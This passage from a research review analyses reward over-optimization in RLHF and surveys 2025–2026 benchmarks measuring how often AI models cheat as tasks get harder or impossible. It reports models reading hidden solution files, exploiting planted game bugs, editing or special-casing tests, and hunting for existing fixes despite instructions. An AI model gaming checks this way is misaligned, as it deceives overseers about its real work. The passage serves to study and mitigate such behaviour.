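Fu and colleagues made a similar comparison with other models and data. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the sigmoid itself, σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference responses from the starting model. They propose that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. PAR's reward always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower bound.

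Subtracting a reference consistently raised win rates for the sigmoid and for tanh, a similar curve. An uncentred sigmoid did much worse than PAR even when PAR used a single reference response. This agrees with the ablation by Wang and colleagues, and in both comparisons the uncentred version used zero as the reference for every prompt. Fu and colleagues don't mention ceilings when they explain the advantage. They say the model learns quickly because it starts out scoring close to its own references, where the sigmoid is steepest, while uncentred scores can start on a flat part of the curve.

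They also compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The table shows selected results after one pass through the data. The win rate compares each trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests, and corrects for response length. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
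|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one SD of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid result is a partial replication. Training on log-sigmoid rewards worked far better than training on raw scores, but the win rate on test prompts still fell as the proxy reward rose. Wang and colleagues tried many KL penalties, whereas this comparison used a weak one, with β = 0.005. At that setting the bound of 2^(1/β) is 2^200, which hardly restrains anything.

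Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum treats every prompt the same, yet it came within four percentage points of PAR. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because it means much of the benefit over one pass doesn't require a separate target for each prompt. One likely reason rescaling did so well is that an exploit with a record score widens the range, which shrinks all later rewards relative to the KL penalty. During a second pass, the win rate of the rescaled reward declined while PAR's held steady. But the two methods differ in the shape of their curves as well as in their references, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the references.

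PAR probably delays exploitation more than it prevents it. At β = 0.005, raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies a response's odds by e^18, or about 66 million, at the optimum. The flat part of the curve still slows learning, so a run of ordinary length may stop before the damage is severe. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid score tracked a judge's preferences up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward 1.4 points above the reference's, and less well beyond that. They also report that PAR did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage was that good performance lasted longer.

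PAR's benefit over raw rewards varied across models and algorithms. With PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under raw rewards but remained stable under PAR, while Qwen3-4B did not collapse under either. With GRPO on Llama, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 under raw rewards. It also fell under PAR, but ended near 0.62. With GRPO on Qwen, the final win rate was slightly higher under raw rewards (0.84) than under PAR (0.81).

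Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps PPO mainly by keeping rewards small enough for PPO's value network to learn. PAR may also help GRPO less because their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can undo the saturation. If half of a group scores 3 points above the reference and half scores 5, PAR gives rewards of 0.953 and 0.993. After the division, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as with raw scores.

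### Ranking responses within a prompt

A more thorough way to fit the target to each prompt is to replace each score with its rank among responses to the same prompt. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) reward a response by the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. If half of them score no higher, the reward is 0.5.

When scores are continuous, the ranks of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The normalizing constant Z(x) in the optimal-policy formula is therefore always β(exp(1/β) − 1). Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre use this to train the model by regression on individual responses, without comparing pairs.

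The formula also limits exploitation. If exploits are the top-scoring fraction f of the starting model's responses, they make up about 1 − exp(−f/β) of responses at the optimum. With f = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is just under 10%, regardless of how far the exploits outscore honest work. With raw rewards, the share depends on that margin. Suppose β = 1 and an exploit again starts at 1% of responses, but scores 2 points above honest work on an easy prompt and 5 points above it on a hard one. It reaches about 7% of responses on the easy prompt and 60% on the hard one.

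In theory, ranking can remove a difference in exploitation between easy and hard prompts, but at β = 0.01 exploits would still reach 63% on both. Ranking also applies equal optimization pressure everywhere, so even a slight bias in the reward model can spread equally good responses across the whole range from 0 to 1.

In experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranking gave the best or nearly the best results on chat and programming tasks. On LeetCode problems, ranking raised the share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Models trained on ranks also showed less bias toward long answers than models trained with DPO. But REBEL, which uses differences in raw reward, avoided that bias too, so the reduction can't be credited to ranking.

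*InfAlign* (2024) reports a related benefit in the reward model itself, which relied less on a planted cue when calibrated. The experiment added a fixed phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested the reward model on pairs where the worse response contained the phrase. Calibrated reward models were more accurate on these pairs than uncalibrated ones. The test was done before any language model was trained against the reward model.

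### Matching a demonstration's score

A reward that flattens above the reference still pays a little for overshooting it. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, penalize overshooting instead. Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration, scores a human-written response y_d to each prompt and gives the model's response the reward

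−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_d))².

A response gets the highest possible reward, 0, when its score equals the demonstration's. In the next table, the demonstration scores 7 on the easy prompt and 2 on the hard one.

| Prompt and response | Raw score | Reward for matching |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, honest answer | 7 | 0 |
| Easy, exploit | 9 | −4 |
| Hard, honest answer | 2 | 0 |
| Hard, strong exploit | 5 | −9 |
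| Hard, weak exploit | 2 | 0 |

The strong exploit, which has the highest raw score on the hard prompt, now has the lowest reward. But an exploit that scores the same as the demonstration gets the same reward as an honest answer.

Rita and colleagues tested the method on writing positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Plain maximization earned nearly the highest possible reward, but a judge model rated the text's naturalness close to zero. Matching the demonstrations produced reviews that were about as natural as those from supervised training on the same demonstrations, and more reliably positive. A carefully chosen KL penalty also worked well, but matching didn't require a search for the right penalty.

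On the second task, summarizing Reddit posts, plain maximization caused no visible harm. The judge rated 99% of its summaries successful, and they scored 5.64 with the reward model, compared with 4.14 for the demonstrations. This left little for a fitted target to improve, which Rita and colleagues attribute to a good reward model.

Matching a score constrains only the properties that the developer measures, and any other property can drift. In the summarization experiment, the model trained to match the demonstrations reached an average score of 4.17, almost the same as the demonstrations' average, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens and the demonstrations only 40. When Rita and colleagues added a second target for length, the average length fell to 39 tokens and the average score stayed close, at 4.23.

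### Limits on the average reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set limits for the whole dataset. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two proxy rewards, one for word overlap with a human reply and one for having the same purpose as that reply, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, a separate evaluation score first improved and then declined. They call the turning point a proxy point.

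They then trained the model to reach the proxy points while staying as close as possible to the starting model. Lagrange multipliers, weights that training adjusts automatically, increased the pressure on a reward when it was below its target and reduced the pressure when it was above. The best version treated the proxy points as exact targets. It outperformed ordinary PPO and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too low sped up early progress but led to a lower plateau, and targets 10% too high allowed over-optimization.

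These limits apply to the average reward. A model can meet a target of 5 by scoring 7 on easy prompts and 3 on hard ones, or by scoring 5 on both, even if scoring 5 on the hard prompts requires exploits. The experiment shows that stopping at the right level helps, but it doesn't test whether that level should vary by prompt. The evaluation also relied on automatic measures of word choice and variety, so its measure of "true quality" was a proxy too.

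Later work also measures where a proxy stops being useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and picks the most cautious of several measured proxy points. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to methods that draw several responses and select among them. It proves that, under its assumptions, expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger, and it finds the peak with a one-time calibration. All these approaches need some access to true quality, and fitting a separate proxy point to every prompt would need far more.

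### Reward models that ignore the kind of question

A reference score can be no more informative than the reward model that produces it. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure in which scores are distributed the same way on very different prompts. Responses to a request for a short story can vary widely in quality, so the reward model should spread their scores evenly. An answer to a question about the capital of New Zealand is either right or wrong, so the model should push scores toward the two extremes.

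Suppose people rank n responses to each prompt from best to worst, and the reward model gives these responses scores r₁ to rₙ between 0 and 1. Standard training maximizes the sum of U(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all pairs in which response i ranks above response j, where U is a fixed increasing function. A large enough network can maximize this sum separately for each prompt. Nothing in the sum depends on the prompt, so every prompt ends up with the same set of scores.

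With three responses and a typical concave U, these scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. If two of the three answers to the capital question are correct, one gets 1 and the other gets 0.5. Reinforcement learning would then favour whatever made people rank one correct answer above the other.

Song and colleagues confirmed the prediction on 8,192 artificial training questions with eight responses each, using length as the true reward. One kind of question had responses of evenly spread lengths, and the other had responses of about 30 or 60 words. With a fixed U, the scores for the two kinds converged to nearly the same distribution, but choosing U for each kind kept the distributions distinct.

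The result is a limited guide to real training because developers usually stop before a reward model fits its data this closely, and many datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt. The remedy also requires someone to label each prompt. But the collapse would undermine any target based on the spread of scores, including an 85th percentile, because the spread would no longer reflect how much better the model could do.

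### Adding a target to a verifier

Flattening a reward does not help when a verifier returns only 0 or 1. Any increasing transformation still gives every accepted response the same reward, so it changes the optimization pressure on a prompt but cannot distinguish honest work from an exploit that the verifier accepts. The experiments with reward models therefore do not test a pass mark shared by all prompts, which is the case where theory predicts the largest effect.

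*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling this gap. In its tasks, a request comes with constraints that a program can check, such as using exactly five numbers. The verifier does not check whether the response answers the request, so ordinary training on such rewards can teach a model to satisfy the constraints and neglect the request.

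Their method, CALIF, adds a target based on the likelihood the starting model assigns to a response given the request alone. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The average log-likelihoods of these two answers set the lower and upper limits of a band for that prompt. A response that passes at least one check earns a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood falls within the band. If its likelihood is below the band, it keeps the ordinary reward. If its likelihood is above the band, it earns nothing, because Yoon and colleagues found that rewarding likelihood without a limit produced repetitive text.

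The experiments involved training models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. The table gives averages, and a language model rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Verifier only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Verifier with the band | 34.6% | 4.59 |

The band prevented the loss of quality but more than halved the gain in satisfied constraints. Some of the protection could come from weaker optimization. A comparison at equal constraint satisfaction would help settle this, as would a run with one band for all prompts. On three other benchmarks, which use more detailed criteria, the models trained with the band beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the models trained on the verifier alone did so in 14.

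The bonus may do the least to prevent exploitation on hard prompts. An off-topic response that satisfies every constraint still earns 1, compared with 1.1 for a response within the band. If all 16 responses in a group pass and half get the bonus, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the difference of 0.1 into advantages of +1 for responses with the bonus and −1 for those without it. But if the only response that passes is off-topic, it gets an advantage of 3.87, and no response in the group scores higher.

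### References that honest work cannot reach

A prompt-specific target helps only if it matches what the model can honestly achieve. Suppose an expert's demonstration scores 4, the model's best honest response scores 1 and an exploit scores 4. With raw rewards, the exploit gets 3 more than the honest response. The log-sigmoid reduces this gap only to 2.4, because it is nearly a straight line well below the demonstration's score. The squared distance increases it to 9. Matching a demonstration therefore pushes hardest on the prompts where the model falls furthest short, which is where the hypothesis predicts the most exploitation.

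References sampled from the starting model avoid part of this problem, since the model can already reach those scores. But the scores may come from exploits. If more than 15% of the starting model's responses are high-scoring exploits, the 85th percentile is an exploit's score. In the programming experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, exploits made up 24% of responses before the measured training began.

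A reference can also be too low, because the starting model's samples show only what it can do before training. If the model rarely solves a problem but could learn to, a reward that flattens just above its initial typical score removes much of the incentive to improve. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, suggest sampling new references from the trained model and starting a second round of training. The target would then rise as the model improved, but it would also rise wherever exploits had spread in the first round.

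### Results by prompt difficulty

Most of these studies report averages over all prompts, so they can't show whether a fitted target helps most where little quality is attainable. A study by Shen, Zhang and colleagues is a partial exception. Its contrastive reward is the raw score minus the average score of several responses from the starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this reward beat ordinary PPO. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, evaluators preferred the response from the model trained with the contrastive reward in 32% of cases and the PPO model's response in 15%, with the rest tied.

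This seems to contradict the finding that subtraction alone changes nothing. The likely explanation is that Shen, Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the result by the ratio of the average raw reward to the average contrastive reward. If the raw rewards average 4 and the contrastive ones 0.5, the factor is 8, which has the same effect at the optimum as dividing β by 8. The improvement could come from stronger optimization or less noisy updates, so it isn't clear evidence for a fitted target.

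They then split the prompts by how well the starting model's responses scored. Compared with ordinary PPO, the contrastive reward tended to produce larger gains on the low-scoring prompts. Their theory had suggested that the method would instead put less weight on hard tasks. That argument rests on the average contrastive reward for a prompt, which doesn't determine how much training changes the model's responses to that prompt.

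The larger gains are also inconclusive, because they are gains in reward and could reflect either better answers or more exploitation. A low starting score is weak evidence that a prompt's attainable quality is low, since a reward model's scores on different prompts have no common zero.

Yoon and colleagues give a more useful breakdown, for prompts where the starting model failed the constraints and the trained model passed. These prompts are more likely to be hard. With the verifier alone, response quality on them fell by 2.05 points, compared with 1.55 over all prompts. With the band, it fell by only 0.28, and average quality over all prompts rose slightly. Both results fit the hypothesis, because quality fell more on the newly passed prompts than overall, and the fitted target removed most of that loss. But the two methods produced different sets of newly passed prompts, and the verifier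 alone produced more of them. Some of the extra prompts may have had no good response that also met the constraints, so the band may have protected quality partly by leaving them unsolved.

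## Cheating rates of finished models as tasks get harder

Finished models are easier to study than training runs because researchers can run the same model on many versions of a task. If uniform targets teach models to exploit the proxy wherever honest work falls short, a finished model should cheat more as a task gets harder, even when the loophole stays the same. Several benchmarks published in 2026 provide evidence about this prediction.

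### Games with planted loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of text games with ways to cheat built in on purpose. The agent plays by calling tools and can browse some files. One file contains the solution, and another contains the game's source code, which has a bug the agent can exploit. The software records each use of either loophole, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

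One experiment varied the difficulty of three games over five levels and left both loopholes in place.

| Game | What changes | Easiest level | Hardest level | Bug in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (find a five-letter word from hints) | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 | Completes a short guess with letters of the secret word |
| Tower of Hanoi (move a stack of disks between pegs) | Number of disks | 3 | 7 | Allows a large disk on top of a smaller one |
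| 15-puzzle (slide numbered tiles into order) | Random moves in the initial shuffle | 5 | 50 | Allows any two adjacent tiles to swap |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 each played every game ten times at every level, for 750 games in all. Hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. The paper plots the rates but does not tabulate them, and ten games per combination of model, game and level are too few to measure the size of the rise precisely. If a model cheats in three games out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

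The order of the cheating rates across the five difficulty levels is stronger evidence than any single rate. If difficulty had no effect and no two rates were equal, the rates would rise at every step only 1 time in 120. A steady rise in most of the fifteen combinations is therefore unlikely to be chance.

The loopholes stay the same as the games get harder, but they become more valuable. An honest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A player who uses a bug to put large disks on small ones needs only 2n − 1. The bug saves 2 moves with three disks (5 instead of 7) and 114 moves with seven (13 instead of 127).

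The same paper also kept the task as Wordle but varied how hard the answer file was to find. In the easiest version, the prompt stated the file's location; in the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. Cheating fell as the file got harder to find. Qwen and Kimi cheated every time when the prompt stated the location and never otherwise.

### Standard and hard versions of the same work

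*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks closer to ordinary office computing: building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. The loopholes are the kind that real evaluations leave open by accident, such as a checking script the model can read or a folder of metadata next to the input files.

Each task has a standard and a hard version. The hard version has two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

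All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. The last column of the table shows how often each model would cheat on them if harder tasks simply gave it more chances to cheat. The calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to cheat at each tool call, so a model that cheats on a fraction h of 12-call tasks would cheat on 1 − (1 − h)^(23/12) of 23-call tasks.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Hard, if only the number of calls mattered |
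|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
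| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the seven models that cheat most, the simple assumption accounts for nearly all of the rise in cheating. These models may be no more likely to cheat at any given moment on a hard task than on a standard one, and may just spend longer in situations where they can cheat. Among the six models that cheat least, cheating rates rose by more than the assumption predicts, although by only 1 to 4 percentage points in total. Thaman interprets the results as a complexity threshold, above which even models that safety training normally keeps from cheating begin to cheat. The small rises are consistent with that interpretation, but they are based on very few runs.

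Thaman acknowledges that an increase such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, from 0% to 1.8%, is not statistically significant by itself, and relies instead on the fact that no model's rate fell. If each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise about once in 8,000 times. That calculation assumes the models' results are independent, but the models all attempted the same kinds of task, so a few hard versions with a conspicuous loophole could have raised every model's rate.

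At least one of the published rates also seems inconsistent with the sample sizes. Each model attempted ten instances of each of the four kinds of task, and each instance has six steps that count separately. Adding the 35 longer chains of steps gives about 275 observations per model, which agrees with the published confidence intervals. But DeepSeek-V3's rate on data pipelines is 0.4%, and a nonzero rate that low requires more than 200 observations, while ten instances of six steps provide only 60. An error of this size would not remove the large differences between models, but it could change the small rates at the top of the table.

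### When in a run the cheating starts

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests to each of 89 realistic command-line tasks, and recorded when agents opened those files. Half of the first exploits occurred in the first quarter of a run, compared with the roughly one quarter expected if cheating were equally likely at every step. Agents often look through the available files at the start, so a longer task may add fewer new chances to cheat than assumed in the table.

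Early cheating also suggests that models sometimes decide to cheat without first failing at an honest attempt. In one published trace of two-guess Wordle, the model read the source code, decided to use the bug and looked for an answer file, all before its first guess. On coding tasks with contradictory tests, *Truthgate* likewise found that a run of failed tests did not predict cheating.

There is also evidence that models cheat as a last resort. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often won and lost several games before they first cheated, and almost always cheated again afterwards. In Thaman's chained tasks, where each step builds on the last, cheating rose sharply at a length of five steps and then levelled off. Step five is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent. If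 only the number of steps mattered, cheating should have kept rising at lengths six and seven. Uncertainty about whether honest work will pass may therefore matter separately from the length of the work, though each model attempted only five chains of each length.

### How the studies measure difficulty

Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks. They classified a task as easy if models that solved it honestly took five minutes or less on average, medium if they took up to fifteen, and hard if they took longer or if no model solved it. The 22 hard tasks therefore include both tasks that take a long time and tasks that no model solved, and attainable quality is low only for the unsolved ones.

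The result is also an average over five models, in runs where the prompt warned them to avoid unintended solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 60% of these runs and each of the other four in 12% to 25%, so Gemini accounts for nearly half of the recorded cheating. If Gemini's cheating rate rose sharply with difficulty, that could explain much of the average rise.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel. The tasks came from the projects' own histories, so a correct fix for each already existed. Gui removed all later versions of the code and cut off network access, then counted attempts to find the existing fix instead of working it out. These included searching deleted project history, contacting the original website and scanning the whole disk. Eight models attempted each task three times, and nearly all the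 models tried to find the existing fix on some tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, tested separately as a baseline, had one recorded attempt, on a build problem where inspecting installed packages was reasonable.

Attempts tended to be more common on tasks that Gui rates as harder. For example:

| Task | Standard deviation of reward | Models that looked for the answer, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a malformed email address in a comment | 0.642 | 0 |
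| Make the path to a formatting tool configurable | 0.698 | 2 |
| Fix a logic error in a video encoder | 0.796 | 3 |
| Fix how a video decoder marks certain blocks | 0.845 | 6 |
| Fix a check for empty modules in a compiler | 1.025 | 7 |

The difficulty rating is the standard deviation of a task's reward over repeated attempts, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. With rewards of 0 or 1, tasks that a model solves 10% or 90% of the time have a standard deviation of 0.3, and tasks that it never or always solves have a standard deviation of zero. Gui chose tasks near the edge of what models can do, so low values in this sample are more likely to mean "easy". But this choice also excludes tasks with very low ceilings, so the pattern can at most show that models look for shortcuts when success is uncertain.

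Long runs are a problem here too. A model counts as having looked for the answer if any of its three attempts contains one of many suspicious commands, some of which have innocent uses, such as listing the installed software libraries. The more a model works on a task, the more commands it runs, and the more chances there are of a match. Gui does not report a correlation between difficulty and cheating, or a comparison that controls for run length.

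A fourth benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a difficulty effect can depend on the definition of cheating. Coding agents had to build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, but the tests of whether those features worked together were hidden. *SpecBench* defines reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

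Some of the gap was plainly due to cheating, as when one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the tests. But an agent that honestly tries to build a kernel and fails to make the parts fit together produces the same kind of gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect from honest failure. The trend therefore reflects both exploitation and incompetence, and program size predicted only about a fifth of the variation.

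### More work or a lower ceiling

The hypothesis concerns inputs where honest work can't reach high quality, but most of these benchmarks get harder mainly by making honest work longer. The three games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* differ in this respect. Tower of Hanoi has a known solution method for any number of disks. Reversing the shuffle solves a 15-puzzle, so one shuffled with 50 random moves never takes more than 50 moves to solve. As long as the game allows enough turns, perfect honest play wins at every level.

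In Wordle, allowing fewer guesses lowers the best attainable win rate. A good player with six guesses can win nearly every game. A player with two guesses can try only one word for each hint the first guess might produce. Each of the five letters in a guess gets one of three colours, so there are at most 3⁵ = 243 different hints, and the player can win for at most 243 secret words. If the secret came from a list of 1,000 equally likely words, even perfect play would win at most 24% of games.

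Hacking rose in the games that get longer as well as in the one that becomes unwinnable, which suggests that it can increase without a low ceiling. But an actual model may make mistakes over the 127 moves of a seven-disk game, so its ceiling may be lower than a perfect player's. Researchers could separate the effects of length and ceiling by plotting the hacking rate at each level against the model's win rate with the loopholes removed. If a model wins every seven-disk game with the loopholes removed, but cheats more with seven disks than with three when they are available, the extra work is the likely cause.

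In Thaman's benchmark, most exploits were probably not making up for work that the models couldn't do. One task asks the agent to extract certain record numbers from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 instead copied the numbers from a metadata file in two calls. With the metadata folder removed, o3 solved the task honestly. Across all models and tasks, closing the loopholes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). The inference is limited because some exploits, such as inventing a model's accuracy figures, would have failed the final hidden checks and never counted as successes.

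A simple calculation shows how effort and success could both matter. Suppose that winning is worth V to the agent. Honest play wins with probability p and costs effort c, while the exploit wins with probability s and costs effort k. If the agent also has some reluctance m to cheat, the exploit is the better choice when

V·(s − p) + (c − k) > m.

A lower ceiling reduces p and makes the first term larger, while more work increases c and makes the second term larger. Either change favours cheating, so a rise in the hacking rate isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

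Raising the stakes, however, affects only the first term. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this with prompts that promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, or told the model that its existence depended on the result. These prompts had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less under the higher stakes. This counts against the idea that any pressure makes models cheat. It would also fit with difficulty affecting cheating more through the effort required than through the chance of success. But the models may not have believed the threats, or may have taken them as a sign that they were being tested.

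How often a model cheats can depend more on what it believes about a task than on the task itself. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier chess experiment in which an agent plays against Stockfish, which is far too strong for it, and can cheat by asking a chess engine for moves. The original prompt said that the test measured the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. When they changed this to chess ability with other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to 0%. Each rate comes from 20 games.

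The opponent, the loophole and the real chance of winning were all the same. One explanation is that models cheat more when they expect honest play to fail. Another is that a model asked to beat the best algorithms may think it is allowed to use an engine, and Phan and colleagues say the original wording left the expectations unclear. Nine recent agents cheated at overall rates of 11% to 78% on the paper's main benchmark, but that benchmark does not vary difficulty.

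Making a task harder can reduce cheating if the exploit becomes harder too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models easy and hard programming problems, each with one incorrect test. To cheat, a model had to pass all the tests, including the incorrect one, so cheating on a hard problem also required solving most of it properly. The easy version had one of the highest exploit rates of their eight settings.

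### What training contributed

Even a clear rise in cheating as tasks get harder has more than one possible explanation, because outsiders rarely know how a company trained its models. A model may have learned to cheat on hard training tasks because nothing else earned a reward there, and kept doing so after training. Or it may have learned to pursue goals efficiently and to cheat whenever that looks easier, which happens more often on harder tasks.

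Comparisons between related models show that training affects cheating rates. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. Thaman describes V3's later training as based mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a similar difference in each of the four kinds of task. Because the two models differ in their whole later training, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone the effect of a particular kind of reward target.

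Comparing R1-Zero with V3 provides a rough check on the idea that R1-Zero learned to cheat specifically when tasks are hard. If it did, the two models should differ mainly on the hard versions of the tasks. The gap in their cheating rates is 18.4 percentage points on the hard versions and 13.3 points on the standard ones, so most of the difference is a general tendency to cheat. R1-Zero could still have acquired this tendency on hard training tasks, because a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others through shared parameters, as in the multiplication simulation.

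Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model exploited its instructions more often in every pair, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. Averaged over models, the relative increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the rest. The researchers consider two explanations. Training for reasoning usually includes many coding problems, so the models may have practised similar exploits there. They may also have become better at noticing loopholes without ever being rewarded for exploiting one. The researchers add that some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complex tasks to cheat at all.

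Gui argues that searching for the fix is a learned habit. Models from different companies used similar commands to search for it, even in an environment where there was nothing to find. In one trace, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project as it stood before a fix, so the fix might still be in the stored history. The model could have learned this from training on tasks that leaked their answers in this way, or from public discussions of the same flaw in well-known benchmarks, which appeared online from 2025.

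A developer could test these explanations by training two models as Helff and colleagues did, one with a flawed verifier and the other with a stricter one, and then giving both the same games at every level of difficulty. If only the model trained with the flawed verifier cheats more as the games get harder, it learned to do so from the flawed rewards, but if both do, the increase has another cause.

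## Behaviour of finished models on impossible tasks

Harder tasks usually take longer, so if models cheat more on harder tasks, the cause could be the difficulty or the length. Honest work can never pass an impossible task, so every pass is an exploit, and the pass rate measures how often a model cheats successfully. The rate understates how often models try to cheat, because failed attempts count as ordinary failures.

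### Tests that contradict the instructions

ImpossibleBench (Zhong and colleagues, October 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests of two existing coding benchmarks. The "conflicting" version of a task has two contradictory tests, like the coding task described earlier. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a result that the written instructions rule out. A one-off task is easier to exploit because a function can pass by treating one input as a special case.

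The benchmark has 103 competition problems and 349 tasks from real software projects, each in both versions. For the software tasks, the researchers confirmed that the altered tests rejected both the project's real fix and an empty change. They could not check the competition problems the same way because they had no standard solutions for them.

The main prompt told models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, o3 passed 49%, and the average over all models was 38%.

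More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. A pass rate does not show whether a capable model is more inclined to cheat or just better at it. Some exploits took skill. GPT-5 once wrote a value that counted as equal to any string, so two contradictory checks both succeeded. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files.

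Models do not always cheat on impossible tasks. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems, where it had no tools and could not edit the test file. With tools, most models cheated more on these problems, even when the tools lowered their scores on the original versions. Zhong and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that models are more inclined to cheat with tools because developers mostly train them with tools.

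### Instructions, feedback and a way to stop

Prompt wording had a large effect on how often models cheated on the conflicting competition problems. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of them when the prompt only asked for a function that met the specification and told them not to modify the tests. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop at a faulty test and not to write code around it, cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Wording mattered less on the software tasks, where switching GPT-5 from the strict prompt to a looser one raised its cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%.

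Letting models submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed, rather than submit only once, raised the average pass rate on the original software tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

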